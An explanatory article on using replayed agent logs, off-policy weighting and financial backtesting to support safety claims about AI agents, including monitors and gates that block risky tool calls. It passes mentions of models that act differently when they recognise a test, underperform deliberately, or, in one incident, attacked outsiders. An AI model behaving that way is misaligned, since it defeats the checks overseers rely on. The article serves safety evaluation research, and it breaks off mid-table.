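# Historical replay and backtesting as evidence for the safety of AI agents

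## What a replay test is and what it is asked to prove

Historical replay tests an AI agent on records of past use. An agent here is a language model that can call tools, such as a search, a database query or a payment, and act on the results. Before releasing a new agent or changing an old one, the developer can run the new version on conversations and sessions recorded with an earlier version and count what goes wrong. Traders have long done something similar, called backtesting, in which they run a trading rule on old market prices to estimate how it would have done. Both methods are attractive because the records already exist and come from real use, and nobody gets hurt if the test goes badly. But the developer wants to know how the new agent will behave after release, and the records come from sessions in which a different agent was acting.

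Suppose a company has a customer-service agent that answers questions about orders, changes delivery addresses and issues refunds. The company wants to switch the agent to a newer model, called the candidate model. It has a year of logs made up of episodes, each a complete recorded run from the customer's first message to the agent's last action. The company wants to know how much it can learn about the candidate from these episodes before any customer uses it.

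### What the log holds and what it leaves out

An episode in the log typically contains the customer's messages, the agent's replies, each tool call and its result, and perhaps a later label such as "complaint". Some companies also run a monitor, a second model that scores each proposed call for risk, and a gate, which uses the score to allow or block the call. Their logs have to distinguish proposed calls from executed ones, as *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) does. A $5,000 refund that the agent proposed and the gate blocked is evidence about the model, while a refund that went out is evidence about the whole system.

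The same work distinguishes three viewpoints that are easy to confuse. The agent chooses an action based on the text in front of it, the gate receives that text plus the proposed action, and the assessor reads the finished log, sometimes with information the agent never had. An assessor who forgets this difference might blame the agent for ignoring a fraud warning that someone added to the account after the agent had acted.

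Small omissions from a log can make a replay test inconclusive. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a made-up episode of four steps, which the monitor scores 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30 for risk. The present gate lets every call through. A stricter gate that ends the episode at the first score above 0.94 would stop it at the third step. If the log records only that harm occurred somewhere in the episode, we can't tell whether the stricter gate would have prevented it, because harm at the second step would have come before the stop, while harm at the fourth would have been avoided. Collecting more episodes with the same gap doesn't help. If the new gate instead refuses the risky call and lets the agent try again, the log can't show what the agent would do next, because the old gate never refused a call.

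Historical records also omit work that never reached the agent. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists several kinds: requests that users never submitted because the old system was slow, tasks that operators diverted by hand, work rejected before it entered the queue, and difficult requests that went to another group. If the company's staff have always handled suspected fraud themselves, the agent's log will lack those cases and make the year's work look easier than it was. Deploying a new agent can also change which requests come in. Customers who find that it handles billing disputes well will bring it more of them, and last year's log doesn't contain those additional disputes.

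### Five ways to run the past again

The forms of replay differ in what the tester holds fixed and what may respond.

Scoring old episodes takes the fewest resources, since the whole episode stays fixed and no agent runs. A person or a model reads finished transcripts to answer a new question. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company, which develops the Claude models, searched roughly 481 million stored transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and then had Claude review the transcripts flagged by that search. For the customer-service company, rescoring can show how often the present agent broke the refund policy, but it gives no evidence about the candidate.

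*Agent Behavior Maps* (2026) uses a variant that does involve the candidate agent. It feeds the recorded history to the candidate step by step and measures the probability the candidate gives to each recorded action, a technique called teacher forcing. If the candidate gives an action a much lower probability than the old model did, it would quite likely have done something else at that step, but what would have followed is unknown.

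Regenerating one reply gives the candidate a little freedom. The tester cuts a conversation just after one of the customer's messages, keeps everything up to the cut (the prefix), and asks the candidate for the next reply. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, replays its own production conversations this way. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, calls the method a "single-turn approximation" of a deployment. If the customer wrote that a parcel never came and the candidate promises a full refund, the tester can judge the promise but can't find out how the customer would respond to it.

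In a saved-state restart, the tester restores the environment as it stood at a recorded step, including its files, database and remaining budget, and lets the candidate agent continue from there. If nobody saved the state, the tester may be able to rebuild it. In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) starts a fresh container (an isolated software environment), re-executes the recorded commands up to the chosen step, then gives the new model the recorded message history and lets it continue. Each such fork has a control in which the original model continues from the same point, because a model doesn't always repeat itself even on identical input. This method suits programming work, where most of the relevant environment is a folder of files. A saved state can't include a customer, so a test of the customer-service agent needs a person or a model to play the customer.

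Tool simulation uses a second model to generate the response to each tool call. It is useful when restoring the real state is impractical or dangerous. For example, a test of whether an unreleased agent issues bad refunds should not issue real ones. To make the responses realistic when simulating programming work, Williams and colleagues give the simulator the original conversation, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past calls and responses, and read-only access to some services. The recorded prefix stays fixed, and the tool responses after it are the model's guesses at what the real tools would have returned.

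The last form rebuilds a past incident to find out what in the situation made it go wrong. After a model tried to attack outsiders during a security test, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reconstructed the case in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (2026). They compressed the original transcript into a summary that ended just before a key event, changed facts in the summary, and let models resume the task with simulated tools and no internet access. Changing the facts can show which information the behaviour depends on. A rebuilt incident can't show how often harm occurs in ordinary use, because the investigators picked that episode for being bad.

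Engineers call a test closed-loop if a real or simulated world responds to what the agent does, and open-loop if the agent is tested against a recording that does not respond. Scoring old episodes is open-loop, and so is regenerating a single reply, because nothing responds to the new reply. Restarting from a saved state is closed-loop for whatever the tester restored. Tool simulation is also closed-loop, but the responses only imitate those of the real tools. The distinction matters especially for agents because, as Gonuguntla states, the action at one step determines what the agent observes at the next. After the first deviation, the point where the candidate first acts differently from the recorded agent, the rest of the recording belongs to a conversation that the candidate would not have had.

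### The market backtest beside it

A market backtest is a clear example of an open-loop test, because the trader's positions don't affect the prices used in the test. *Backtesting Trading Strategies with GAN To Avoid Overfitting* (2022) describes a backtest as a function that takes a path of past prices and the trader's position on each day (1 for a bet on a rise, −1 for a bet on a fall, 0 for neither) and returns a single number for how good the strategy was. The assumption that positions don't affect prices is nearly true for a small trader, since buying a hundred shares of a large company hardly moves the price. The equivalent assumption for a customer-service agent fails from the first reply, because what the customer writes next depends on what the agent wrote.

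The single number is usually the Sharpe ratio:

Sharpe ratio = (average return − safe rate) ÷ standard deviation of returns

Suppose a rule returned 2%, 8% and 14% in three successive years while government bonds paid a steady 2%. The average return is 8%, which is 6 points above the safe rate. The standard deviation, a measure of how widely the yearly returns scatter around their average, is also 6 points, so the Sharpe ratio is 1. A second rule returned −10%, 8% and 26%. Its average is the same, but its standard deviation is 18 points, and its ratio is only 0.33. (Analysts usually quote the ratio per year, because its size depends on the length of the period.)

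The Sharpe ratio can fail to reflect the risk of rare, large losses. A fund that sells insurance against market crashes collects steady premiums and shows a high ratio until a crash comes. This matters for safety because an agent's low rate of small mistakes can similarly hide a rare large one.

Finance also distinguishes between in-sample data, which somebody used to choose a rule, and out-of-sample data, which played no part in the choice. The trader might pick the best version of a rule on the first 400 days of a price series and then apply it unchanged to the next 400. Live trading is also out-of-sample, and *In-Sample and Out-of-Sample Sharpe Ratios for Linear Predictive Models* (2025) treats it as normal that a strategy does worse there than on the data that shaped it. The customer-service company could write the agent's instructions using the logs from January to September and set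 aside October to December. Those last three months are out-of-sample at first, but they become in-sample if somebody runs the test on them and adjusts the instructions because the result was disappointing.

### Four kinds of safety claim

"The new agent is safe" is too vague to test against any log. A safety claim here means a stated conclusion about harm in one particular deployment. *Organising Trajectory Evidence* counts the model, prompt, policy documents, tools, permissions and environment as parts of the system under assessment, since changing any of them may change what the agent does. The company might want to make four kinds of claim, and they need different evidence.

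One claim a replay test may be asked to prove is a harm rate, such as "In its first three months, the new agent will grant a refund against policy in fewer than 2 of every 10,000 conversations." Proving this requires a sample that resembles those three months and a grader (the person or model that labels each conversation) with a known error rate. The sample is harder to get than it looks because a statistical claim must be about a defined distribution of runs, and a log alone does not define one. For example, logs from a year that includes the Christmas rush may be a poor guide to a spring launch.

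It is often easier to support a claim that compares the new agent with the present one, such as "The new agent will reveal one customer's details to another no more often than the present agent does." The company can give both models the same prefixes and use the same grader. If the grader misses a third of each model's leaks, both measured rates will be too low, but the comparison will still be correct. The company should rerun the old model in the test set-up rather than use its recorded replies, because those came from the live system, and differences between the two set-ups could be mistaken for differences between the models.

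Another possible claim is that new failures stay below some frequency: "No kind of misconduct that the present agent doesn't show will occur in more than 3 of every 100,000 conversations." That is about the threshold Williams and colleagues set in advance for ChatGPT traffic. To support this claim, the company needs a great many conversations and a search that can recognise a failure nobody has described yet. A grader built to catch improper refunds, for example, will miss invented delivery dates.

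A claim that catastrophic behaviour is absent, such as "The new agent will never wipe the order database," is different because it covers every run the system could produce, including those that no customer has provoked so far. No number of good episodes can prove it, though a single bad one would refute it. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) acknowledges that a failure occurring once in ten million conversations is unlikely to turn up in a run of one million, and it retains a role for red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the model fail. Some of the best evidence for such a claim may come from the agent's permissions rather than the model's behaviour. If the permissions do not allow deletion, the company mostly has to check that the agent cannot get around them.

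### How a good result can mislead

Replay can go wrong in four main ways, whichever claim the company has in mind. First, the recording does not change in response to the candidate's actions, so the test never reaches the situations those actions would create. Second, the best-scoring candidate may have been lucky. A company that tries forty sets of instructions on the same logs and keeps the best one has partly selected for the accidents of that year, an error that *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) calls backtest overfitting. Third, the candidate may have information from after the recording (look-ahead bias), as when its training data contains news of a product recall that nobody knew about on the day of the recorded conversation. Fourth, new products, new customers or new kinds of fraud may have appeared since the recording, so that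 even a faithful replay describes conditions that no longer hold.

A language model can sometimes tell that it is being tested, a problem that does not arise in the classic backtest because a trading rule cannot notice that its prices are old. This recognition, called evaluation awareness, may change how the model behaves. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, use the term only for the ability to tell an evaluation from real deployment, and treat separately the propensity to think about being tested and act on it. A model could have the ability but little of the propensity, in which case the test result might still be sound.

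The resulting error can make a model look either safer or less safe than it is. As Li and colleagues point out, a model may behave well because it thinks it is being tested, or badly because it concludes that actions in a simulation have no consequences. It may also deliberately underperform on tests of its abilities. Real conversations contain fewer signs of a test, such as exam-style questions, which is one reason developers like replay. More elaborate replays can reintroduce such signs, for example through a simulated warehouse that answers every query a little too neatly or an order number that doesn't match anything in the restored database. A candidate that concludes from these signs that the customer is fictional may be careless with the refund, or more scrupulous than it would be with a real customer.

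## What a log can say about an agent that acts differently

Even if the candidate never suspects that it is in a test, the log records only what followed the old agent's actions, and the company wants to know what would follow the new agent's. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) studies the same problem in the system that places advertisements on the search engine Bing, asking how the system would have performed if a different model had been in use when the data were collected. According to the paper, replaying old data answers that question when the tester knows every causal link between the change and the outcome. An image classifier meets this condition, because the photographs stay the same whatever labels it gives them and the tester can compute the penalty for a wrong label. A run on old photographs therefore gives the score the new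 classifier would have had.

With a customer-service agent, the unknown link is the customer. The agent's reply affects the customer's next message in a way that nobody can compute. Bottou and colleagues make the same point about users.

Filling the gap with logged conversations in which the old agent happened to do what the new one would do can mislead. Bottou and colleagues illustrate this with an old comparison of two treatments for kidney stones. Open surgery succeeded in 78% of 350 patients, and a less invasive procedure succeeded in 83% of another 350. Yet surgery did better on both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). The less invasive procedure looked better overall because doctors had used it mostly on small stones, which are easier to treat with either method.

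The company's log could mislead in the same way if the old agent granted quick refunds mainly to long-standing customers. Few of those refunds would turn out to be fraudulent, and a new agent that granted them to everybody would do worse than the log suggests. The company can compare like with like if it knows who the long-standing customers were. It can't correct for something that influenced the old agent and left no trace. (Language models have an advantage over doctors here, since a log can hold everything the model read before it acted.)

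### How much of a log survives

Until the candidate first deviates from the recorded actions, the recording accurately shows what it would have seen. If the candidate matches the recorded action with probability *p* at each step, given that it has matched so far, it matches a whole episode of *T* steps with probability *p*ᵀ. With 95% agreement per step, about 13% of 40-step episodes can be replayed to the end (0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.13).

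| Agreement per step | 10 steps | 40 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 90% | 67% | 37% |
| 0.95 | 60% | 13% | 0.6% |
| 0.90 | 35% | 1.5% | 0.003% |

The remaining episodes are also a poor sample. They tend to be short and routine, and almost any agent would do the same thing in them, while a safety test is mostly about the episodes in which the two agents act differently.

Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, list several reasons why even an unchanged agent rarely repeats itself when rerun: the model's output can vary even at settings meant to remove randomness, the tools read data that has since changed, and retries alter how many times a step runs. Gonuguntla measured how far action sequences drift apart after a fork, on a scale where 0 means identical and 1 means nothing in common. When the smaller of two models continued its own work from an early point, the distance was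 0.63, and when the larger model took over, it was 0.93. The distance was 0.19 when the larger model continued its own work and 0.91 when the smaller one took over. Without the control runs, in which each model continued its own work, a tester would have attributed all the drift after a handover to the change of model.

Some tools continue the replay after the agent deviates from the log. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a "mock" mode that reruns an old investigation with a new model, supplies the recorded tool outputs, and compares the two models' inferences and verdicts. This needs few resources and touches no live system. If the verdicts agree, the new model interprets the old evidence as its predecessor did, but the test can't show whether it would have looked for the same evidence.

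Chawla and Koul's software is stricter. It replays chosen steps from the record, runs the others live, and raises an error if a recorded step occurs more or fewer times than it did originally. They tested it on six small incidents, including one where an agent sold 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000, in response to a request for a trade of about $1,000. Replaying every step from the record failed both the faulty code and the repaired code, because the order tool never ran. Running the tool live distinguished the faulty code from the repaired code in all six incidents. Chawla and Koul used simulated models and wrote the incidents and the checks together, so the results demonstrate the mechanism but are weak evidence of how many faults it would catch elsewhere. They also made 192 small alterations to the repaired tools, and no test built from their recordings could have detected 110 of them,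 because each recording exercises only one input.

### Logs with randomness in them

Off-policy evaluation is the branch of statistics that estimates how one decision rule would perform using data gathered under another. Its simplest method needs a log in which the old rule chose at random. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) developed this method in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* for the Yahoo front page, which featured one news story for each visitor. For some of its traffic, Yahoo featured a story drawn at random from a pool of about 20. The evaluator applies the new rule to each of these logged visits in turn. If the rule picks the story that was actually featured, the evaluator keeps the visit and records whether the visitor clicked; otherwise, the evaluator discards it. The click rate among the kept visits is the estimate for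 the new rule.

This works because Yahoo chose each visitor's story at random, so the visits that the evaluator keeps are a fair sample of all visits. If Yahoo had shown sports stories only to sports fans, a new rule that featured sport for everyone would have matched the log only on visits by those fans and looked far better than it was. The drawback of random choice is that the method discards most of the data. With *K* possible stories, it keeps one visit in *K*, so some 40 million events logged over ten days would leave roughly 2 million. That was enough data, and the estimated click rate came very close to the live rate on each of the ten days.

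A rule that keeps learning during the test is harder to evaluate this way. *Improving offline evaluation of contextual bandit algorithms via bootstrapping techniques* (2014) points out that news stories last from a few hours to two days. Their click rates also fall as they age. If the rule can use only one logged visit in 20, stories age 20 times as much between the visits it learns from as they would in live use. An agent that keeps a memory from one customer to the next would have the same problem.

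For agents in general, the obstacle is the number of steps. If the customer-service agent had five possible moves at each of ten steps, a candidate would match a randomly generated episode about once in 9.8 million tries. No company would generate such episodes with real customers, because the agent would have to choose at random whether to issue refunds.

### Importance weighting

Importance weighting uses all the logged events and weights each one by how likely the candidate is to take the logged action, relative to the old agent. Suppose the old agent granted refunds in 10% of disputes, chosen at random, and the candidate would grant them in 30%. In 1,000 logged disputes, the 100 refunds led to 20 cases of fraud, and the 900 refusals led to 9 wrongful losses for customers. The candidate is three times as likely to grant a refund, so each logged refund counts three times. It would refuse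 70% of disputes rather than 90%, so each refusal counts 0.7 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.78 times. The candidate's estimated harm rate is (20 × 3 + 9 × 0.78) ÷ 1,000, or 6.7%, compared with 2.9% for the old agent.

An episode with several steps gets the product of its steps' ratios:

*w* = [π_new(*a*₁ | *h*₁) ÷ π_old(*a*₁ | *h*₁)] × … × [π_new(*a*_T | *h*_T) ÷ π_old(*a*_T | *h*_T)]

Here *h*ₜ is everything the agent has read by step *t*, *a*ₜ is the action in the log, and π is the probability that the new or the old agent gives to that action. The estimated harm rate is the average of *w* × *y* over all logged episodes, where *y* is 1 for a harmful episode and 0 for a harmless one. The probabilities of how customers and tools behave are the same for both agents, so they cancel out of the formula. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026)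 shows this for agents built on language models. This is the method's main attraction, because nobody could compute the probabilities for customers.

Its weakness is that it multiplies the weights from every step. The average product is always 1, but the products vary more widely with each added step. In the refund example, the average squared weight for one decision is 0.1 × 3² + 0.9 × (0.7 ÷ 0.9)² ≈ 1.444. If the agent faced a similar, independent choice at every step, the average squared weight for a whole episode would be 1.444ᵀ, where T is the number of steps. That is about 39 for ten steps and about 2.4 million for 40. A common rule of thumb divides the number of logged episodes by this figure to estimate the effective number. By that rule, 2.4 million logged episodes of 40 steps would be worth about one episode of the new agent. The estimate would depend on a few episodes with enormous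 weights, and most logs would contain none of them.

*Breaking the Curse of Horizon* (2018) named this problem the "curse of horizon". It affects more than one formula. *Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2017) proves that the number of episodes needed can double with each added step, even for a popular variant that accepts some bias to make the weights steadier. Another refinement weights each outcome only by the choices that came before it, but *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) found that this doesn't always reduce the variance. *Breaking the Curse of Horizon* avoids multiplying weights across steps by comparing how often each agent visits each state. That helps when states recur, as they do in a board game, but an agent whose state is the full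 text of a conversation may never be in the same state twice.

Weighting loses much less of the log when the change to the agent is small. If the candidate granted refunds in 11% of disputes where the old agent granted 10%, the average squared weight over 40 steps would be about 1.05, and the log would lose less than 5% of its effective size. Weighting might therefore work for a light edit to the agent's instructions, provided that the edit shifts the probabilities this little. It is unlikely to work for a different language model. A language model's actions are pieces of text, and two models can assign very different probabilities to the same sentence even when both would grant the refund. The company could make the ratios less extreme by grouping replies into "grants" and "refuses", but it would then have to assume that the wording doesn't affect what the customer does next.

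Liu and colleagues consider the weights impractical for agents that act over many turns. Instead, they train a model on the logs to predict what the environment would return, and run the new agent against those predictions. Errors in the predictions can carry over from one step to the next.

### Support, and what to do without it

Bottou and colleagues showed that weighting can work in a deployed system when each decision is independent of the others. Bing requires an advertisement to reach a minimum score, called a reserve, before it can appear in the prominent place above the search results. For five weeks, on a slice of traffic totaling 22 million pages, the system multiplied the reserves by a random number that averaged 1 and fell between 0.52 and 1.74 in 95% of cases. The researchers reweighted those pages to estimate the number of advertisements, clicks and revenue that other reserves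 would have produced. They then lowered the reserves by about 18% on a second slice of live traffic, and the results closely matched the estimates. The randomness slightly raised the number of prominent advertisements and had no significant effect on clicks or revenue.

The customer-service company could do the same with a setting where a little randomness does no harm. It might require the agent to ask a member of staff about refunds above a limit that varies randomly between $40 and $60, and then use the log to assess any fixed limit in that range. Bottou and colleagues had to assume that the advertisements on one page did not affect later pages, and the company would similarly have to assume that one customer's refund doesn't change what other customers ask for.

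The same log would provide no evidence about a limit of $500. Statisticians say that the log lacks support there, because the old agent never produced the situations the new one would create. The ratio in the formula is undefined where the old agent's probability is zero and the new agent's is not. In the Bing experiment, the uncertainty grew sharply once the reserves left the range that the random multipliers had covered.

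When the log doesn't cover some of what a candidate agent would do, an analyst can still put bounds on its rate of harm. Bottou and colleagues discard the records with extreme weights, then assume the best and the worst about the part of the candidate's behaviour that those records were supposed to represent. Suppose the log covers what the candidate would do in 92% of disputes, and harm in those disputes adds 1 percentage point to the overall rate. The other 8% might all be harmless or all be harmful, so the overall rate lies between 1% and 9%. Ten times as many logs from the same agent would make the 1% more precise, but the company needs a different kind of record to narrow the 8-point gap.

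### Agreeing, stopped and continuing episodes

Ordinary agent logs seldom contain deliberate randomness. If the present gate lets every call through, the log contains no refusals, so reweighting it cannot estimate what would happen after one. Zhao and colleagues designed their framework, AGENT-RISK, for logs like this. It runs the changed rule on the recorded inputs of each episode and sorts the episode by what happens at the first deviation from the log.

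Their four-step toy episode, whose risk scores peak at 0.97, can fall into any of three groups, depending on the gate. A gate that acts on scores above 0.98 never intervenes, so the episode matches the log and its recorded outcome can be used unchanged. A gate that ends episodes at scores above 0.94 stops it. Any harm before the stop then counts, and the company has to declare how large a loss to count for the stop, because no logged episode ends that way. If a gate refuses the call and allows a retry, the episode continues, and the log doesn't show how it would have ended.

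In an invented log of 1,000 such episodes, 700 have no score above 0.94, and 20 of those are harmful. The gate would act in the other 300, and 12 of those are already harmful by then. If the gate stops the episode, the harm rate is (20 + 12) ÷ 1,000, or 3.2%. If it refuses and lets the episode continue, any number of the remaining 288 could become harmful, so the rate lies anywhere from 3.2% to 32%.

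Both calculations assume that nothing else changes, including the model, the tools, the customers and the software that serves the model, and that the agent does not anticipate the change. The log can't confirm either assumption. Zhao and colleagues deliberately broke the second by announcing the gate in the agent's instructions. The gate ended 181 of 400 episodes when it was announced and 153 of 400 when it wasn't, though 10 episodes were harmful in each case.

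Replay of stopping gates predicted harm rates well where the assumptions held. The main tests ran in a sandbox where an agent works at a command line. Harm there means running a command that breaks the rules, such as one that connects to the network or changes files outside the permitted folders. Replay of one log predicted harm in 3.9% of episodes, and harm occurred in 3.0% of 1,000 live runs. In a simulated airline booking service, where harm means a booking change that breaks the airline's written policy, replay predicted 46.3% and live runs gave 46.2%. Zhao and colleagues note that their margin of 3 percentage points for calling this a match was loose for a gate that removed only about 5 points of harm.

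The amount of harm assigned to a stop deserves more suspicion than those numbers suggest. In the log behind the 3.9% prediction, the gate would have stopped 37% of episodes before any harm, and the calculation assumes that none of them would lead to harm afterward. If about one in six did, the true rate would reach 10%. A customer-service agent that stops halfway through changing an order could easily cause such harm.

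### What the log has to record

Zhao and colleagues prove that, in general, a log can settle the agreeing and stopped episodes only if any two episodes that look the same in it would also contribute the same amount of harm under the change. The toy episode fails this test if its log, however long, does not show when the harm occurred.

In the invented log of 1,000 episodes, suppose that 50 of the 300 episodes in which the gate would act were harmful at some point. If we don't know when the harm occurred, we can only say that the stopping gate's harm rate is between 2% and 7%. Knowing the timing lets us calculate the rate as 3.2%.

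The same thing happened with real logs. Using 300 command-line episodes that recorded the step at which each harm occurred, Zhao and colleagues could certify with 95% confidence that a stopping gate's harm rate was at most 0.064. When they deleted the timing of the harms, this upper bound rose to 0.159. Missing timing can sometimes be recovered. In the airline setting, rerunning an automatic checker on the logged tool calls recovered it for all 1,200 episodes.

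The paper also recommends collecting logs under the most permissive gate that is still safe. Such a log shows what happens when calls go through, so it can be used to assess any stricter gate that stops episodes. It can't show what a looser gate would let in, because it doesn't record what would have followed the calls that were blocked.

### Restarting the episodes that stay open

When an episode continues after the agent departs from the log, the remaining option is to collect new evidence from that point. Zhao and colleagues recorded 7,200 command-line episodes with no active gate, saving the sandbox state before every step that a gate might later block. They then assessed two gates that refuse risky calls and let the agent retry. The first gate would intervene in 14% of the episodes and the second in 41%. Only those episodes needed a restart, from the state saved just before the first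 refusal. The researchers fixed their predictions before reading the results of the live runs.

| Estimated share of harmful episodes | Gate 1 | Gate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Log alone | 0.244–0.345 | 0.100–0.451 |
| Gate ignored | 0.345 | 0.345 |
| Refusal treated as the end of the episode | 0.245 | 0.100 |
| Blocked calls deleted, rest of the recording kept | 0.311 | 0.190 |
| Log plus restarts | 0.279 | 0.158 |
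| Live runs | 0.288 | 0.165 |

Their rule for approval allowed harm in at most 25% of episodes and required success in at least 37%. The log alone was not enough to decide on either gate. With the restarts, the rule rejected the first gate and approved the second, and the live runs led to the same decisions. Treating each refusal as the end of the episode would have led to approval of the first gate if the 0.245 was taken at face value. Keeping the rest of the recording unchanged after a refusal gave estimates about 0.02 too high. That error was fairly small and the resulting decisions happened to be right, but the researchers could not have known from the log that it would be small.

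Once the log existed, the restarts used 15% as many agent calls as the full live tests of both gates, and about half as many as a smaller live test that would usually have reached both decisions. This reduction depends on having stored the states in advance. Zhao and colleagues stored 16,456 states and later worked out that 6,332 would have been enough to estimate harm for every gate of this type.

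The accuracy of a restart depends on how closely the restored state matches the original. If restored runs misjudge the chance of harm by at most 5 percentage points, and 41% of episodes need a restart, the overall estimate is off by at most about 2 points. When an error of that size is larger than the gap between the true rate and the permitted ceiling, more restarts can't settle the decision. Zhao and colleagues checked that the restored files matched the originals, but they did not check everything else that might differ. In all four of their comparisons, live harm was higher than the restart estimates, by 0.001 to 0.008.

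Gonuguntla rebuilt states by repeating the recorded commands, compared each command's return code (the number that signals success or failure) with the original, and found one mismatch in 11,702. This is reassuring, but a command can succeed both times and leave different files behind.

Starting a test from the wrong state can distort its result. In another test by Zhao and colleagues, a second agent took over a task that another agent had left unfinished. The second agent broke the rules in 11.5% of live handovers and in just under 12% of runs that started from a saved copy of the first agent's workspace. It broke them in 17.8% of runs that used the same tasks but started from a clean workspace.

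### When the change is a new model

These methods work best for changes to the software around the agent. Zhao and colleagues also tried a new model on 99 logged episodes, with the same inputs and random seeds, and it reproduced none of them, while the old model reproduced all 99. Exact agreement was very fragile, because changing just the numerical precision, or the low-level code that does the arithmetic, left only one or two of the 99 intact. The 95% agreement per step used in the earlier calculation was generous by comparison, since it would have preserved nearly half of all episodes that ran to 15 steps, the usual limit in this sandbox.

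These results come from two sandbox settings and one family of open-weight models, which anyone can download, at sizes of 14 and 27 billion parameters. The agents were not trying to evade oversight, and Zhao and colleagues leave open how to bound the harm from an agent that recognises oversight. A larger model might agree with its predecessor more often, particularly if the tester counts two commands as a match when they are worded differently but have the same effect. The tester would then have to show that the effects are the same.

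Restarts also measure something different when the model changes rather than the gate. With a new gate, the same agent produced the steps before the refusal, so the changed system would have reached that state too. A candidate model that resumes at step 12 inherits 11 steps of another model's work and might never have reached that position itself. The restart therefore measures how the candidate handles an inherited situation, which is the right test for a company that switches models in the middle of a task. It also allows a fair comparison of two models in the same position, but it does not give the candidate's harm rate over whole episodes. Zhao and colleagues conclude that estimating that rate for a release requires logged cases that match what the new model does, wide bounds, or new runs from the first step. A new run of the customer-service agent would take only the customer's opening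 request from the log, and would need simulated tools and a person or program to play the customer from there.

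## How picking the best result inflates it

Even if the company's replays follow every candidate accurately to the end of each episode, backtest overfitting can mislead it, because the best score among many candidates is partly luck. *Backtest overfitting in financial markets* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2016) explains this with a headache pill that does nothing. If each trial has a 5% chance of wrongly finding that the pill works, a firm that tests it in twenty colours can expect one colour to appear to cure headaches.

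Much of the mathematics comes from finance, because a computer can run thousands of trading rules over the same prices in minutes.

### The best of many worthless rules

Bailey and colleagues start with a rule that has no skill, so its true Sharpe ratio is 0, but its measured ratio will differ from 0 by luck. If the returns are independent and follow a bell curve, the annual ratio measured over *y* years has a standard deviation of about 1/√*y*. For one year that is about 1, so a single rule with no skill scores above 1 in about 16% of one-year tests.

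Now suppose a researcher tries *N* such rules, all independent of each other, on one year of data and keeps the best. On average, the best ratio will be approximately

E[max] ≈ (1 − γ) × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/*N*) + γ × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(*N*e))

Here γ is about 0.577, e is about 2.718, and Z⁻¹(*p*) is the value that a standard bell-curve variable stays below with probability *p*. For ten rules the formula gives 1.57, even though all ten, including the winner, have an expected future ratio of 0.

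With *y* years of data, the expected best ratio is E[max] ÷ √*y*. For 45 rules, the two Z⁻¹ terms are about 2.01 and 2.40, so E[max] ≈ 0.423 × 2.01 + 0.577 × 2.40 ≈ 2.24. The square root of 5 is also about 2.24, so on five years of data, luck alone should give the best of 45 worthless rules a ratio of about 1, which many investors would find attractive.

Turning the formula around gives the minimum backtest length, which is the number of years needed to keep the expected best ratio of worthless rules down to a chosen level:

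minimum length in years ≈ (E[max] ÷ chosen level)²

| Independent rules tried | Expected best ratio on one year | Years needed to keep it at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.39 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 1.57 | 2.5 |
| 45 | 2.24 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 2.53 | 6.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.26 | 10.6 |

The first few dozen trials cause most of the inflation. Trying 1,000 rules instead of 100 adds only about four years to the required backtest length.

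If someone tries 45 worthless rules on five years of data, the chance that at least one shows a ratio of at least 1 is about 44%, and it takes some 235 rules to raise that chance to 95%. Bailey and colleagues therefore overstate the risk when they write that anyone who tries more than 45 is "almost guaranteed" to find such a rule. They are right that the minimum length is only a necessary condition, because a researcher who meets it exactly can still expect luck to produce a ratio of 1.

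Real trials are seldom independent. In another example from the same paper, a computer tries 8,800 versions of a monthly trading rule on about four years of random prices, varying the day of purchase, the holding period, the loss at which the rule sells, and whether it bets on a rise or a fall. The best version has a ratio of 1.27. If the 8,800 versions had been independent, the formula would predict about 1.9. A ratio of 1.27 is what it predicts for roughly 100 independent rules, which makes sense because buying on the 11th of the month and buying on the 12th earn nearly the same returns. (This was a single random series, so the figure of 100 is rough.)

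The winner can also do worse than average later. Bailey and colleagues simulated prices that tend to drift back to a long-run level. The trading rule with the best record had often profited from an unusually large move, then lost money as the move reversed. The better a rule did in the first half of these simulations, the worse it did in the second.

### Testing each half of the record against the other

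The usual safeguard is a hold-out, a part of the record that the researcher sets aside until the end. In *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting*, Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) consider this unreliable for trading because the researcher often already knows what the market did in the held-out years, a short hold-out gives a noisy answer, and the method does not account for how many rules the researcher tried. However, the number of rules tried does not bias the estimate if nobody has seen the hold-out and the researcher uses it only once, on one chosen rule.

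Their alternative is combinatorially symmetric cross-validation, which repeats the selection many times within one record and checks how each choice turns out. The researcher starts with a performance matrix that has a row for each day and a column for each rule tried, then cuts the rows into an even number of equal blocks. The made-up example below has four rules and four blocks. Its entries are percentage returns, and we rank the rules by total return instead of the Sharpe ratio to keep the arithmetic short.

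| Block | Rule W | Rule X | Rule Y | Rule Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | −1 | 3 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| C | −6 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| D | −2 | 0 | 5 | −4 |

There are six ways to choose two blocks out of four. For each choice, the researcher finds the rule that performs best on the chosen blocks and checks how it ranks on the other two.

| Blocks used to choose | Winner and its total | Winner's total on the other blocks | Its place there |
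|---|---|---|---|
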